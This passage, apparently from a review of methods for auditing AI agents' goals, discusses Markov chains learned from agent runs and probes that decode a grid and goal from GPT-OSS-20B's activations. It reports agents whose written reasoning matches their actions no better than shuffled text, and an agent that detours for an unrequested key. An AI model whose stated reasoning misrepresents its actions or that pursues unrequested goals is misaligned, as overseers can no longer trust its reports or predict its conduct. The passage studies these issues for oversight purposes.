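|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common steps to success | 1 | 7 |
| Short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
| Longer written guide | 5 | 13 |
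| One suggestion at each step | 17 | 23 |

In the last version, a program follows the agent's progress through the chain and suggests a single next action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues think this works best because small models lose their place in longer instructions. The program also steers the agent away from repetition and dead ends, so the chain may not be the only reason this version works best. The results show that the chains store useful knowledge, but it is largely knowledge of what works on these 12 computers. The researchers marked which runs had succeeded, so the chain's end point reflects their criterion for success rather than a finding about the agent's goal.

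The category names add still more purpose to the model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues want the categories to "preserve behavioral intent", and the response categories, such as "exploitable", describe how useful each response is. A response is only exploitable for someone who wants to exploit it, so the language model must assume a purpose to assign that category. A chain that runs from "discovery" to "exploitable" to "success" looks like a plan largely because of its labels.

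In Pan and colleagues' robot machines, an algorithm formed the clusters before a language model named them, so a bad name could mislead a reader but not change the machine. Here the categories come first, so a bad one changes which states Alergia merges. The categories may also be unreliable. When Oderinwale had four language models classify coding runs, models from different families agreed barely more often than chance. That was a different classification task, but an auditor could run the same check here by having two unrelated models name the categories without being told the agent's task. A pattern that appeared in the chains learned from both sets of categories would be more trustworthy.

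Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the chain doesn't explain some of the agent's behaviour. In one example, the agent had found everything it needed to finish. The chain shows that it finished immediately in 30% of such cases and otherwise explored further. In one run it made an unnecessary check, and the researchers write that they don't know exactly why. The agent might have been cautious, followed a habit, or failed to notice that it could finish. These explanations predict different behaviour if, say, the prompt penalizes each extra step, but the chain describes only runs without such a penalty.

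The chain's probabilities also mix the agent's choices with the computer's responses, because each state combines the two. The researchers note that IOAlergia could learn a model that treats actions and responses separately. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) builds Markov chains from agents' runs by clustering the steps. It requires statistical checks before anyone relies on a chain, including a test of how much history the next step depends on.

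The reasons that agents write down as they work can suggest hypotheses about their goals, but the auditor has to test these against behaviour. Oderinwale compared agents' written reasons with the actions in the log. For Claude 4, only about half of the actions mentioned in its reasoning matched what it did (0.50), which was no better than the match with shuffled reasoning (0.54).

### Looking for a goal inside the model

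With access to a model's weights, researchers can look for its goal in the network's activity. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight OpenAI model that sometimes detoured for a useless key. They gave the model the grid as text, with A for the agent and G for the goal, and told it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible.

The agent's moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, so it showed a preference even when following it added no steps. A machine with one state per activity would miss all of this. It would have a state for each of the four moves and could show that "left" tends to follow "left", but it would not include the goal or the key.

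The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the network's activity just before the model began to reason. Given that activity and a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network was right for about 70–75% of cells, compared with 39% for a linear probe in the same setting. The reconstructed maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, but even on the largest grids the best estimate of the goal's location was on average less than two steps off. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

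A second type of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It was much less accurate over longer sequences. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, though guessing would do so in about 0.1%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the network's activity represents from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

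They then tested whether the agent's mistakes make sense given the map of the grid decoded from the network. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This would be a valuable way to distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence, but the evidence is mixed. The agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%), and between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The researchers attribute the poorer fit to their method of picking one cell as the goal from a blurred map. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate cells, but allowing more candidates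 also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

Decoding the goal's location shows that the network's activity carries information about where G is. This is unsurprising, since the prompt contains both the grid and the instruction to go to G. A model told to avoid G or describe the grid might well represent G's location too. One could test this by changing the instruction while keeping the grid the same. If the probe worked equally well under every instruction, it would be detecting G's position on the grid rather than the model's goal of reaching it.

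Decoding also doesn't prove that the network uses the information to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked. Copying all the layers changed it, but only at the words that describe the grid or immediately before the answer. Copying all the layers there is close to giving the model the other grid or the other answer, so it has the same weakness as copying a recurrent network's whole memory vector. By contrast, Mini and colleagues redirected their maze-solving agent by changing activity in a single layer. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information in GPT-OSS-20B is spread across layers, and they leave its causal role open.

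The key is the more interesting target for an auditor because it attracted the agent even though nobody told the agent to collect it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their probes had no category for keys, so the study doesn't show how the network represents them. Probing for the key's location could be a first step, especially if the signal were stronger in runs where the agent makes a detour. Researchers would then have to weaken that signal and see whether the detours stop.
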